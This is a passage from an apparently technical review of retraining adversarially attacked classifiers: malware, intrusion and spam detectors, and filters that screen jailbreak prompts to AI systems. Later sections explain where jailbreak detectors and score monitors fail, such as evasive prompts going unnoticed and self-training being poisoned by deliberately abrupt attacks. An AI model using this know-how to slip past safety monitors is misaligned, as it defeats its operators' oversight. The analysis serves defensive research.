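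The zeros came from the step that resets edited features to permissible values. It undid every edit to the static features, so the classifier received the original apps. On dynamic features, an average of 0.00 edits per app survived in the emulator data and 0.57 in the phone data. The attack therefore hardly altered anything, and even a model with no robustness would have produced the same result on static features.

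The Android study recognises this and bases its main conclusions on FGSM, but it also says that SPSA's impact shows up more in lower adversarial accuracy (the share of altered apps that a model classifies correctly). That can't be right for static features, because if no edit survives, adversarial accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy and any decline with age is due to drift.

### How much of the lost robustness is drift

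The study's main measure, RobustDrop, is adversarial accuracy in the same-year baseline minus adversarial accuracy on later data. Under FGSM, RobustDrop grew with the number of years between training and testing. In the emulator data, the rank correlation between that gap and RobustDrop was 0.76 for static features and 0.68 for dynamic features. In the phone data, it was 0.69 for static and 0.56 for dynamic. A correlation of 1 would mean that every longer gap brought a larger loss.

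RobustDrop combines the two terms of the equation above, though, so it rises even if the attack gets no better. For never-updated models using dynamic features from the emulator data, average RobustDrop was 18 percentage points. FGSM lowered accuracy on the later apps by 1.5 points, from 74.3% to 72.8%, so the attack can account for at most about 1.5 of the 18 points, and almost all of the drop is ordinary drift.

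The correlations also don't separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its training year. Only one combination, training on 2008 and testing on 2020, gives a gap of twelve years, and only three give a gap of ten. The longest gaps therefore all involve models trained on the earliest apps. Those models might have done badly on later data because Android was new and their training data was unrepresentative, rather than because of their age.

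The study's adversarial amplification factor is more relevant to the question. It divides the attack success rate on later data by the rate in the baseline year, so it is unreliable for SPSA and the dynamic features, where the baseline rate is near zero. For FGSM on static features, the median factor for never-updated models was 1.015 in the emulator data and 0.999 in the phone data. The attack therefore typically overturned about the same share of correct decisions on later apps as in the training year, much as in case A.

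Some models became easier to attack. For early training years and static features, adversarial accuracy often fell faster than ordinary accuracy, and in the phone data the attack success rate rose. The study reasonably describes the effect as dependent on the configuration, and its results give little support to a general claim that detectors become easier to attack as they age.

### Whether retraining made the models harder to attack

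The table gives the study's results for FGSM on static features.

| Apps and training data | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | RobustDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, one year, never updated | 0.807 | 0.498 | 0.222 | 0.105 |
| Emulator, all years so far | 0.827 | 0.563 | 0.256 | 0.036 |
| Emulator, all years, size-matched | 0.805 | 0.539 | 0.288 | 0.068 |
| Emulator, last three years | 0.807 | 0.508 | 0.298 | 0.105 |
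| Phone, one year, never updated | 0.861 | 0.596 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| Phone, all years so far | 0.874 | 0.615 | 0.236 | 0.014 |
| Phone, all years, size-matched | 0.865 | 0.642 | 0.188 | 0.036 |
| Phone, last three years | 0.860 | 0.530 | 0.278 | 0.068 |

In the table, the Android study's attack success rates are higher with every kind of retraining than with none, in both sets of apps. The study nevertheless concludes that expanding-window retraining reduces attack success. That conclusion fits the RobustDrop results better, since RobustDrop fell sharply with the full expanding window.

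Even that fall is partly due to how the study defines RobustDrop, because each protocol has its own baseline. In the phone data, retraining on all years cut RobustDrop by 8.2 points but raised accuracy under attack by only 1.9. The rest of the apparent improvement seems to come from a lower baseline.

The columns are also inconsistent with one another. A model that is right about 80.7% of apps, and loses 22.2% of those correct decisions under attack, should still be right about at least 62.8%, but the first row gives 49.8%. The two accuracy columns imply that the attack overturned at least 38% of correct decisions for the never-updated models and at least 32% after retraining on all years, which would mean retraining helped, whereas the reported success rate implies that it did harm. Each row summarises many models and pairs of years, and medians in particular need not agree with one another,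 but these results can't settle whether retraining helps, because the answer depends on which columns are used.

For dynamic features, retraining lowered accuracy and raised the attack success rate. In the emulator data, accuracy without an attack fell from 74.3% for models that were never updated to 60.5% for models trained on all years, although the training sets were more than ten times as large. The attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 3.1%. Training on the last three years gave 63.4% accuracy, and training on the size-matched sample gave 53.9%. The phone data showed the same pattern, with smaller losses.

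Old system-call records may mislead a model about newer apps. That would explain why the three-year window beat the full one, and it would also fit the large gains Berruz Chungata and colleagues got by discarding old files at every retraining. But it doesn't explain why a single year did better still. The protocols may simply cover different mixes of years. In the emulator data, the size-matched training sets averaged 3,668 apps, while the single-year sets they should match averaged 2,220, which would be odd if both averages covered the same years. In the phone data, both averaged 3,747 apps.

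All these success rates also cover benign apps that the attack made look malicious, so they mix missed malware with false alarms.

### An attacker with up-to-date data

The study can't show whether retraining makes an attacker's knowledge go out of date, because the researchers trained the surrogate on the same data as the target. Whenever they retrained the target on newer apps, the attacker also got a surrogate trained on those apps. To test a stale attack, they would have had to keep the surrogate from, say, 2014 and use apps altered with it against a target retrained on data up to 2016.

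On static features, there is no consistent sign that newer training data makes a classifier harder to attack for someone who has the same data as the defender. If attacks succeed more often after retraining, the target may have become weaker, or the additional data may have made the surrogate a better copy of the target, so that its attacks transfer more often. Attacking the seven models directly would separate these effects, at least for the neural networks, whose gradients an attacker with full access could compute.

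### Attackers who know nothing about the model

The attacker at the other extreme has no access to the detector and so can't know that it has aged. In *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) call this attacker's changes "blind". They wanted to know whether blind changes increase or reduce the damage that drift does to a network intrusion detector.

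Researchers used several years of recorded traffic, benign and malicious, from an organisation with more than 300 machines. They altered the malicious packets themselves, so a real attacker could have sent the altered versions, and compared each altered attack with the original. One case study covered 8 days and the other 4 years, and together they included 48 detectors. The alterations lowered the detection rate under drift, but some worked against the attacker.

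Comparing altered and unaltered versions of the same traffic is the right way to separate the effect of drift from that of the attack. It also reveals backfires, which the attack success rate leaves out. The invented counts below are for the old detector from case A, with some backfires added.

| | Caught when altered | Missed when altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught when unaltered | 520 | 130 | 650 |
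| Missed when unaltered | 70 | 280 | 350 |
| Total | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

The detector misses 350 flows before the attacker changes any of them. The changes get another 130 past it, for an attack success rate of 20%, but they also cause it to catch 70 flows it would have missed. The attacker gains only 60 flows overall, and recall falls from 65% to 59%.

A change can backfire only on an input that the detector would otherwise miss, so more changes can backfire against an old detector, which misses more, than against a new one. If a new detector misses 50 flows in 1,000, at most 50 changes can backfire. In the table, a change reverses the detector's decision 20% of the time, whichever decision that was. An attacker making such changes gains on average only while the detector's recall on unaltered flows is above 50%. Below that, the attacker would do better to change nothing, but has no way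 to know this.

In practice, an attacker who knows roughly what normal traffic looks like can choose changes that are more likely to hide an attack than to expose it, so the attack can be strong even if the attacker doesn't know the model.

Even against a blind attacker, retraining can restore accuracy that the detector lost to drift. Suppose retraining raises recall on unaltered flows from 65% back to 95%, and the attacker's blind changes still reverse one decision in five. Of 1,000 malicious flows, the retrained detector would catch 950 if they were unaltered. After the changes, it catches 760 of those 950, plus 10 of the 50 it would have missed, for a total of 77%, compared with 59% before retraining. The attack success rate is still 20%, so by that measure the detector is no harder to attack, but 180 fewer of the 1,000 malicious flows get through.

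## Retraining on attacks that have been seen

In the last example, retraining left the blind attacker's success rate unchanged because the new version had learned nothing about the attacker's changes. In *REPLICANT*, hardened detectors kept stopping nearly all fixed attacks through monthly updates only if the updates included altered apps. The operator in that test generated the altered apps itself. An operator who learns from real attacks has to wait until one arrives and somebody notices it.

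### The response chain

After an attack arrives, the operator must notice it, label examples of it, train a new version of the classifier on them and deploy it. The attack keeps working until then, and the slowest step largely determines how long that takes.

Suppose an operator takes five days to notice an attack, two days to label examples, two hours to train and one day to test and deploy, or about eight days in total. Cutting the training time to one second would shorten the response by 1%, while halving the time to notice the attack would shorten it by 31%. The label delay, which covers both noticing and labelling, accounts for seven of the eight days. A delay of seven days is plausible for filters that screen prompts to AI systems. Leong (2026) writes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that labels typically don't arrive in real time,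 and that periodic checks may find a problem only after days or weeks.

With a fixed retraining schedule, labelled examples go unused until the next training run, which is on average half the retraining interval away. Moving from weekly to daily retraining would cut the average response time in this example from 11.6 days to 8.6. Moving from daily to hourly would save less than another half day.

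Whether eight days is too slow depends on how long the attack lasts. If an attacker sends messages at a steady rate for *L* hours, and a new version arrives after *T* hours and stops every later message, it stops a share of

1 − *T*/*L*.

For an attack that lasts 20 hours, a two-hour response stops 90% of the messages, and a response that takes a day stops none.

Phishing attacks can be quick. In a keynote on Facebook's defences, Stein (2011) charted one over about 20 hours, in thousands of messages an hour, and listed the importance of latency among the ways the problem differs from ordinary machine learning. He also divided the contest between attacker and defender into a repeating cycle of four phases: attack, detect, defense and mutate. *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* quotes Facebook's definitions of the first two. During the attack phase nobody has detected the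 attack, and during the detect phase the system "is forming a coherent response". The attacker controls both phases. The defender then has control from its response until the attacker returns with a changed attack.

*Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the system that Facebook built to make these checks in real time. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that it checked up to 650,000 actions a second under the supervision of 30 people, and that it could learn and act without their approval. Its actions, including its mistakes, could therefore take effect at once. People still dealt with the worst attacks. In Facebook's *My first year fighting spam*, an engineer describes joining a team called Recon & Response in 2011, which fought the most pressing threats and built more defences when things were quiet.

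### Spam filters that learned the attack

Email is convenient for testing learning from attacks, because users supply labels when they mark messages as spam. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied spammers who pad their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A naive Bayes filter weights each word separately, by comparing how common it is in spam and in legitimate mail, and adds up the weights. A maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights, but chooses them all together to separate the two classes as well as possible. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that Lowd and Meek attribute partly to users' labelling errors.

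The simulated spammer could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them. A quick search for useful words took about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, and a thorough one took more than 60,000. Lowd and Meek then split 10,000 newer messages in half. They applied the attack to the spam in one half, retrained the filters on that half, and tested them on the other. The table shows how much spam the filters blocked under attack, as a percentage of what the original filter blocked without an attack.

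| Filter and word search | Original filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, quick | 37.5% | 100.0% |
| Naive Bayes, thorough | 12.8% | 101.4% |
| Maximum entropy, quick | 0.2% | 100.3% |
| Maximum entropy, thorough | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The attack got almost all spam past the original maximum entropy filter. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. They also blocked slightly more unaltered spam than before.

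Lowd and Meek call these experiments preliminary, and the conditions favoured the filter. It had a large batch of correctly labelled attacks. To give those messages more weight, they tried one to 100 copies of each in the training data and kept the number that worked best on the test messages. They ran a single round and describe no new search for words against the retrained filters. They write that the value of retraining depends on "the relative responsiveness of the attacker and the filter", and they "assume (and hope!)" that the filter is faster.

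The number of test messages needed to find a new word list gives some idea of how often the filter would have to be retrained. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter. Suppose a spammer sends 10 million emails a week and each update makes the current list useless. With weekly retraining, a thorough search against naive Bayes adds only about 0.6% to the messages the spammer has to send. With hourly retraining, each list works for about 60,000 messages, fewer than the search takes. A quick search would still add only about 5%, so the spammer would probably switch to quick searches and add more words to each message. Hourly retraining would also require the operator to get labels within the hour.

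They also found that adding random dictionary words to a message raised its spam score in both filters. Many spammers were already using this older version of the attack, which suggests that the filters had learned from real mail to associate such words with spam.

### Learning from one or two examples

Filters for harmful prompts can learn an attack from far fewer examples. The test by Peng and colleagues described earlier covered six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, a language model made 1,000 attempts to write jailbreaks similar to the one observed example. Jailbreaks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% of the time when it also trained on the generated ones, averaged over the original strategies and new variants of them.

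Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly in testing. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules to block the observed jailbreaks, also cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 15-fold. It did much worse on the new variants, because different wording can easily evade such rules.

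Peng and colleagues' experiment leaves out the slowest step, which is noticing a successful attack and labelling it correctly. The filter starts with an attack for which the operator has already done this. They assume the operator can identify a harmful response after sending it to the user, perhaps through a review that is too slow to run during the conversation. They suggest rewarding people who report jailbreaks and improving monitoring, but they did not measure how long either would take. They also designed the new variants in advance, so no attacker was responding to the updated filter. The tests date from 2024 and used GPT-4o and two smaller models, so the success rates apply to systems of that time.

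Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate noticing as well as training. They began with a test of LlamaGuard, a widely used filter, which blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% to 50% of the same prompts disguised by three kinds of jailbreak. Their own filter is a small language model that checks how unusual each prompt is. For a prompt x, it takes the numbers f(x) that the model computes internally and measures their distance from the average for each class of training prompt, safe or unsafe:

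d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)].

Here μ is the class average and Σ describes how the numbers usually vary together. A deviation counts for more if training prompts rarely deviate in that direction. If the smaller of the two distances is larger than it is for 99% of training prompts, the filter treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and trains on it immediately. The update changes only a small set of added weights, to limit how much the filter forgets.

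Yang and colleagues tested the filter on ten kinds of jailbreak. It needed between 2 and 38 updates to reach its best detection rate for each kind, with a median of two. Each update took 0.6 seconds, so retraining can be fast, at least for a small model. The filter's F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. When one filter learned all ten kinds in sequence, it detected every test prompt of each kind after training on that kind.

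However, the test did not include the hard part of labelling, which is telling attacks apart from unusual but harmless prompts, such as a question in a rare language. Every prompt in the stream of updates was a jailbreak that the monitor had already flagged correctly, so a filter that learned to block everything unusual would have scored just as well on the jailbreaks.

In its reported test, the monitor flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It must have wrongly flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. Suppose the same rates held on a service where 1,000 of every 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks. The monitor would flag about 955 jailbreaks and 3,400 ordinary prompts. If the filter learned all of them as attacks, nearly four in five updates would teach it to block an ordinary prompt. The real share could be higher or lower, because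 two-thirds of the ordinary test prompts were harmful requests in plain language, and the monitor might wrongly flag harmless prompts at a different rate.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

In self-training, the classifier labels its own training data, so an analyst doesn't have to. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* on 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones, dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and similar sources. The other 3,000 were simulated uses of 76 jailbreaks from a website where visitors voted on which ones worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, favouring those whose vote counts were high or rising fast, and paired each with a different harmful request.

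They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to detect jailbreaks, using the first month's labelled prompts. Without updates, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then tried two kinds of weekly update. In one, the detector trained on the true labels of all the prompts so far. In the other, each version labelled the next week's prompts, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. The table gives recall over the whole period.

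| Updates after the first month | Recall, 1% false positive rate | Recall, 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, as much as training on true labels did. But an operator would still need some human labels to choose the threshold, because measuring a false positive rate requires true labels for benign prompts.

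The detector also benefited because the same jailbreaks recurred. When 3,000 prompts are drawn from 76 jailbreaks, each jailbreak appears about 39 times on average, so a version of the detector that has learned one has many chances to block it. This is a reasonable model of jailbreaks that people share online, which Piet and colleagues believe make up most of the jailbreaks seen so far. If an attacker uses a jailbreak only once, learning it doesn't help the operator unless the next one is similar.

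The most important limitation is the assumption that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design jailbreaks to avoid it. As with the old malware archives, the drift isn't a response to the detector, which did not exist when people wrote the jailbreaks. The results therefore show that retraining can keep up with jailbreaks as they spread and change, but not how quickly people would write different ones if the detector started to block them.

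### Retraining frequency and label quality

After a month of labelled data, it made no difference whether the detector trained on its own labels weekly or monthly. In the last month of the dataset, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate on either schedule, compared with 94.5% for the static detector.

Frequency mattered more when the researchers gave the first version only one week of labelled data. The table shows recall for each retraining interval.

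| False positive rate and labels | One week | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, true labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1%, own labels | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.3%, true labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 0.3%, own labels | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

The static detector, which was not retrained, caught 98.0% at a 1% false positive rate and 95.5% at 0.3%. At 1%, self-training therefore did worse than the static detector on every schedule. At 0.3%, weekly self-training helped, but self-training at longer intervals made almost no difference.

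With true labels, waiting two months between updates made the detector at most 0.2 percentage points worse. New jailbreaks must have resembled older ones closely enough for a two-month-old detector to catch nearly all of them. In this dataset, an operator would gain more from better labels than from more frequent updates. That might not hold if attackers were looking for prompts that the current detector missed.

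Piet and colleagues ran each of these schedules only once. When they repeated their main experiment ten times, the static detector's recall had a margin of error of two percentage points, so the half-point gap between weekly self-training and no retraining may be due to chance. The decline with longer intervals is a little more convincing because it appears at both false positive rates.

Forms of self-training that take less compute also did badly, even with a month of labelled data at the start. One kept only the half of each week's prompts that the detector was least certain about. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the static detector. Another trained only a final layer on top of the unchanged language model. This version caught 99.9% of jailbreaks when trained with true labels, but 95.6% with its own labels, less than the 96.4% it caught without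 updates.

### Why self-training needs gradual change

A simple model shows why the retraining interval matters more when a detector labels its own data. Suppose each jailbreak is a point on a line, and the detector detects anything within a distance of 1 from a jailbreak it has been trained on. The furthest of these is at 0, and new jailbreaks appear in successive weeks at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on. A static detector starts to miss them in the third week.

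A detector that trains on its own labels every week correctly labels the jailbreak at 0.4, and training on it extends the detector's reach to 1.4. It then learns the jailbreak at 0.8, and each later jailbreak stays within its reach. If the detector updates every four weeks instead, the jailbreaks at 1.2 and 1.6 arrive before its first update. It labels both benign and then trains on those mistakes. Training on true labels would correct them at the same update.

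A sudden change causes the same failure even with weekly updates. If the next jailbreak appears at 1.5 instead of 0.4, the detector has no correct label to learn from. Retraining more often would only make the detector learn its mistake sooner. An attacker who understood this could cause such mistakes deliberately.

Piet and colleagues tested their detector on two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, whose prompts differ greatly from the human-written jailbreaks in the dataset. It caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts. If the weekly retraining had included these prompts with the detector's own labels, about nine in ten would have been labeled benign. Peng and colleagues' filter could probably have learned to catch these attacks from a few examples, but only after someone had identified those examples as attacks.

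### Noticing what the classifier misses

To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that classifies prompts by their effects instead of their wording. It takes only prompts that produced a harmful response and tests whether the suspected jailbreak also makes a model answer other harmful requests. The table compares it with the self-trained detector on the new attacks.

| Attack | Self-trained detector | Monitor of effects |
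|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, all prompts | 9% | 40% |
| GCG, all prompts | 12% | 59% |

At a 1% false positive rate on the main dataset, the monitor caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response, but only 81.5% of all attempts. It can't block an attack's first use, since it needs the response as input. It is more useful for finding examples that an analyst can label for the next update. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful response, and the monitor caught three-quarters of those.

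A cheaper approach is to watch only the scores that a classifier gives to incoming prompts. Leong tested this on four classifiers that screen prompts for AI systems. The monitor compares a window of recent scores with an earlier set from benign prompts. Write F(s) for the share of scores that are at or below s. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two sets,

D = max |F_recent(s) − F_earlier(s)|,

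exceeds a threshold chosen from attack-free data. With windows of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect a change. But in these tests the stream switched all at once from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is much easier to detect than a few attacks among ordinary requests.

If attacks make up a share *m* of recent prompts and the benign ones are unchanged, then, apart from chance, D can be at most *m*. With 100 scores in each set, chance produces a D of about 0.19 or more in one comparison out of twenty, so an attack that makes up 5% of prompts would be too small to distinguish from chance. In Leong's simulations, the monitor detected the change 80% of the time only once attacks made up 20% of prompts, and it then took about 365 prompts. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share but took about 930 prompts.

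False alarms are also more common on realistic traffic. The score monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on benign prompts from five sources, including programming questions and creative writing. An operator can lower the rate by choosing the threshold on representative traffic, but each new use of the service may raise it again.

Score monitoring works worst on attacks that get past the classifier, which are the ones an operator most needs to find. Leong added 22 prompts altered to evade one classifier to that classifier's stream. Most received scores typical of safe prompts, and the monitor failed to detect a change in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing two classifiers worked better. In another test, a classifier that the attacker had not targeted flagged 37 of 49 prompts that the targeted one had scored as safe. This fits the results from Predict-Detect, which also detects attacks by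 looking for disagreement between models.

An alarm doesn't identify which prompts are attacks, so an analyst still has to find and label them before the operator can retrain. Leong also tested an automatic adjustment for use while labels are missing. It changes how readily the system declines to decide, without retraining the classifier. The target is for the system's answers to include the correct label 90% of the time. On rephrased harmful prompts, the adjustment raised that share from 39.5% to 78.5% for one classifier. For the other three, the share rose by at most ten percentage points on any kind of change tested.

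The adjustment failed because it estimated how closely each old example resembled the new prompts from hundreds or thousands of internal numbers per prompt. With that many numbers, it could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it treated all the old examples as equally irrelevant. Reducing the count to 32 numbers per prompt brought two of the three failing classifiers close to the 90% target, but Leong tested this on only one kind of change. These are one researcher's results and still need independent replication.

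## Attackers who also keep up

Most of the attackers described so far prepared an attack once and kept using it. Premise 5 of the argument for retraining concerns an attacker who notices that an update has broken an attack and builds another. The premise holds only if the attacker needs more resources to rebuild than the operator needs to retrain. An operator who tests each new version only on old attacks can't tell from those tests whether this is true.

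In the linear detector, a stale attack that shifts an input by e fails if the input's new score s is at least e cos θ. An update that turns the weights by 90 degrees therefore stops every stale attack on inputs that the new version would otherwise catch. But an attacker who knows the new weights can shift the input along them instead, and then needs only a shift larger than s, whatever the angle θ. If s is 1 both before and after the update, a shift of 1.1 along either version's weights evades that version. The 90-degree update reduces the survival rate of stale attacks to zero but leaves the detector as easy to attack as before.

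An update makes new attacks harder only if it raises s, which means moving malicious inputs further from the boundary than the attacker can shift them. Breaking old attacks only destroys the attacker's earlier work, so its value depends on how quickly the attacker can redo that work.

### Who responds to whom

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) moves first and the other (the follower) responds. Research on people who change their inputs to get a better result from a classifier usually assumes that the operator leads by deploying a classifier and that everyone adapts to it immediately. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the players' relative speeds decide their roles. The slower player leads because its choice stays fixed while the faster one responds.

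Their example is a spam filter that the operator retrains every couple of hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. To use invented numbers, suppose a spammer can send either a blatant advert, which earns 100 clicks a week if it always gets through, or a close copy of a legitimate newsletter, which earns 30. The filter can learn to block any wording of the advert it has seen, but it can't block the copy without blocking real newsletters too.

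| Who updates how often | Clicks from advert | Clicks from copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter weekly, spammer every two hours | about 99 | 30 |
| Filter every two hours, spammer weekly | about 1 | 30 |

In the first row, the spammer rewords the advert within two hours of each update and loses 2 of the week's 168 hours. In the second, each new wording works for only two hours. Faster retraining cuts the spammer's clicks from 99 to 30, which is a large gain for the operator. The fall is smaller than the 99% that a test on old adverts would suggest, because a spammer who expects the filter to respond will choose the message that does best after the response.

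Zrnic and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the faster player has time to settle on its best response between the slower player's moves, and that attackers learn from experience well enough to do about as well, on average, as with the best single choice. Under some further mathematical conditions, the contest then approaches the outcome in which the slower player leads. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, following is never worse than leading. Write L for the operator's loss, θ for the classifier and μ for the attackers' choice. Then

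max over μ of (min over θ of L) ≤ min over θ of (max over μ of L).

The left side is the operator's loss when attackers commit first, and the right side is its loss when the operator does.

Both sides can even do better when the operator follows. In one of the paper's examples, a linear model predicts an outcome, and people can shift their features by up to B to raise their predictions. With B = 2 and true coefficients of length 1, having the operator follow instead of lead cuts its loss beyond unavoidable noise from 0.4 to 0.25, and people raise their predictions by 0.5 instead of 0.4. When people lead, they shift their features by only 1, because a larger shift would cause the operator to fit smaller coefficients to those features.

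Speed here includes label delay, so a spammer who changes weekly is still faster than a filter that retrains every two hours on three-week-old labels. The theorems also apply only when one side is much faster than the other, so they don't establish who leads when both sides update daily.

### When reacting is nearly as good as planning

A fast operator still has to respond well. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) compares a defender who only reacts to attacks with one who plans. Its model is a network of places an attacker can reach, joined by steps such as moving from a web server to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the steps, and spending more on a step makes it costlier for the attacker to use. In each round, the attacker sees the current division, chooses a path and collects the rewards along it. The reactive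 defender doesn't know that a step exists until an attacker uses it.

The reactive strategy gradually moves budget towards the steps that attackers have used. After T attacks, the attacker's average profit exceeds what it would have been against the best fixed plan by at most

B √(log|E| / 2T) + B (log|E| + c) / T,

where |E| is the number of steps and c depends on how hard they are to defend. With 100 steps and c = 1, this is about 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and less than 2% after 10,000. The fixed plan in the comparison comes from someone who knows the whole network in advance.

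The result requires that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move budget without penalty, and that the defender can observe past attacks. Planning works better against a catastrophic attack because there is no next round in which to apply what was learned. Reacting can work better when the planner doesn't know what attackers want. If there are ten equally exposed targets and attackers value only one, a planner who can't tell them apart spends nine-tenths of the budget on the others.

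Barth and colleagues also warn against overreacting to the latest attack. They recommend considering all past attacks but giving older ones exponentially less weight. For a classifier, this is an argument against a training window so short that it includes last week's attacks but not last year's.

Unlike the argument for retraining, this theorem doesn't depend on the attacker's knowledge being out of date, since the attacker sees the current defence. But it guarantees only a result close to that of the best fixed defence, which may be poor if no classifier using the available features can resist the attack. Retraining is also less predictable than moving a budget, because a negative flip can appear anywhere, while an operator who moves money away from a step knows which step is now weaker.

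### Attacking a classifier before release

An operator can also attack a new version of its classifier before anyone else does. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) turns this into a retraining loop called RAD.

1. Train a classifier on the current training data.
2. For each malicious input in the original data, use a model of the attacker to find the best altered version against this classifier.
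3. Add any altered inputs that are new, labelled malicious, and keep everything already there.
4. Repeat until the attacker model produces nothing new.

In tests on spam and handwritten digits, the loop stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. It simulates in the laboratory several cycles of attack and response that would otherwise happen after release.

When the loop stops, the training data already contains the modelled attacker's best reply to the final classifier for every original malicious input, so the classifier's training errors include its errors on those replies. If it misses 12 malicious items in the enlarged data, counting originals and altered versions together, the modelled attacker can get at most 12 of the originals past it. Formally, RAD minimises an upper bound on the lowest loss that any classifier of that type could achieve against this attacker. If the final classifier still makes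 many errors, the bound is high and the guarantee is weak. An operator who removes or reweights the added inputs, for instance to keep the two classes balanced, loses the guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on the attacker model. For many models in the literature, finding the best alteration is computationally intractable, so the operator has to approximate it, and a real attacker may find a better one. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen use a search that improves one feature at a time from many random starting points, and they extend the bound to allow for the chance that the search misses the best alteration. The extended bound covers an attacker who searches better under the same rules, but not one who can make changes that the operator left out of the model, as in REPLICANT's test of a detector trained against half the available techniques. It also doesn't cover new malware that appears after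 the training data was collected.

### Hardening a detector that changes every month

Li, Akil and Bertino, whose 2026 test of a Windows malware detector was described earlier, examined whether hardening survives this kind of drift. Their detector, AdvDA, learns from a fixed set of labelled files from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled files from the current month. Part of its training pushes it to represent old and new files so similarly that a second network can't tell them apart, which helps it apply what it learned from the old files to the new ones. The researchers updated it with July's files, tested it on August's malware, and repeated the process monthly through December, for five tests in all. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before.

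The researchers built every attack against the version of the detector in service. AdvDA turns a program into an image. The white-box attack worked in feature space, changing each pixel by up to 2 or 8 brightness levels out of 255. The black-box attack used the detector's score to choose how to rewrite each program.

The white-box attack succeeded every time against the unhardened detector in all five months, even though the detector was updated each month. The black-box attack succeeded far less often, but the monthly updates probably contributed little to that. Li, Akil and Bertino attribute the low rate to the detector's design, which tends to smooth out small local changes. On the same malware, the attack succeeded against a different detector more than 90% of the time.

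They then hardened the detector by including altered files in each update. Each figure in the table is an average over the five months and, except for training time, over three false positive rates. The white-box column is for the larger pixel changes.

| Altered files used in training | White-box success | Black-box success | Recall, unaltered files | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
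| Pixel changes, new files only | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| Pixel changes, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten programs, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Rewritten programs, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Robustness to pixel changes carried over from old files to new ones. The white-box attack succeeded 79.5% of the time against a detector hardened on the new files alone, and including the old files cut this to 12.1%. With smaller pixel changes in both training and attack, including the old files cut the success rate from 28.6% to 3.2%. But when a detector was hardened on old and new files with small changes, attacks with large changes still succeeded 75.9% of the time.

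For rewritten programs, adding the old files to the training data gained less than two percentage points and cut recall on unaltered malware by more than half. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that each rewriting is too specific to its program to help the detector much with others. The experiment's design may also have contributed to these results, because the altered malware replaced the originals in training, whereas RAD keeps both.

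Black-box attacks succeed least often against the detector in the table's last row, but it is by far the worst detector. If its recall and the attack success rate apply to the same files, it catches about 30% of rewritten malware, compared with 61% for the detector with no hardening and 66% for the one hardened on new files only. These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers measured attack success only on malware that all nine models detected, between 54 and 541 files per test.

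Neither kind of hardening protected against the other attack. The black-box success rate varied greatly from month to month, so the small differences among the first three rows mean little.

The training times also bear on premise 5. Rewriting the newly labelled malware for one update took about half an hour on 30 parallel processes. An attacker with similar equipment and direct access to the detector's scores could do the same soon after each monthly update, although most attempts would fail. The operator needs only about 15 minutes to train the basic detector, but must first label 500 files. In this setting, rebuilding the attack could easily take less work than updating the detector. The study didn't test one month's altered files on the next month's version, so the updates may also have caught files that evaded the previous version. If so, that benefit lasted only until the attacker ran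 the tools again.

### Defences that keep changing

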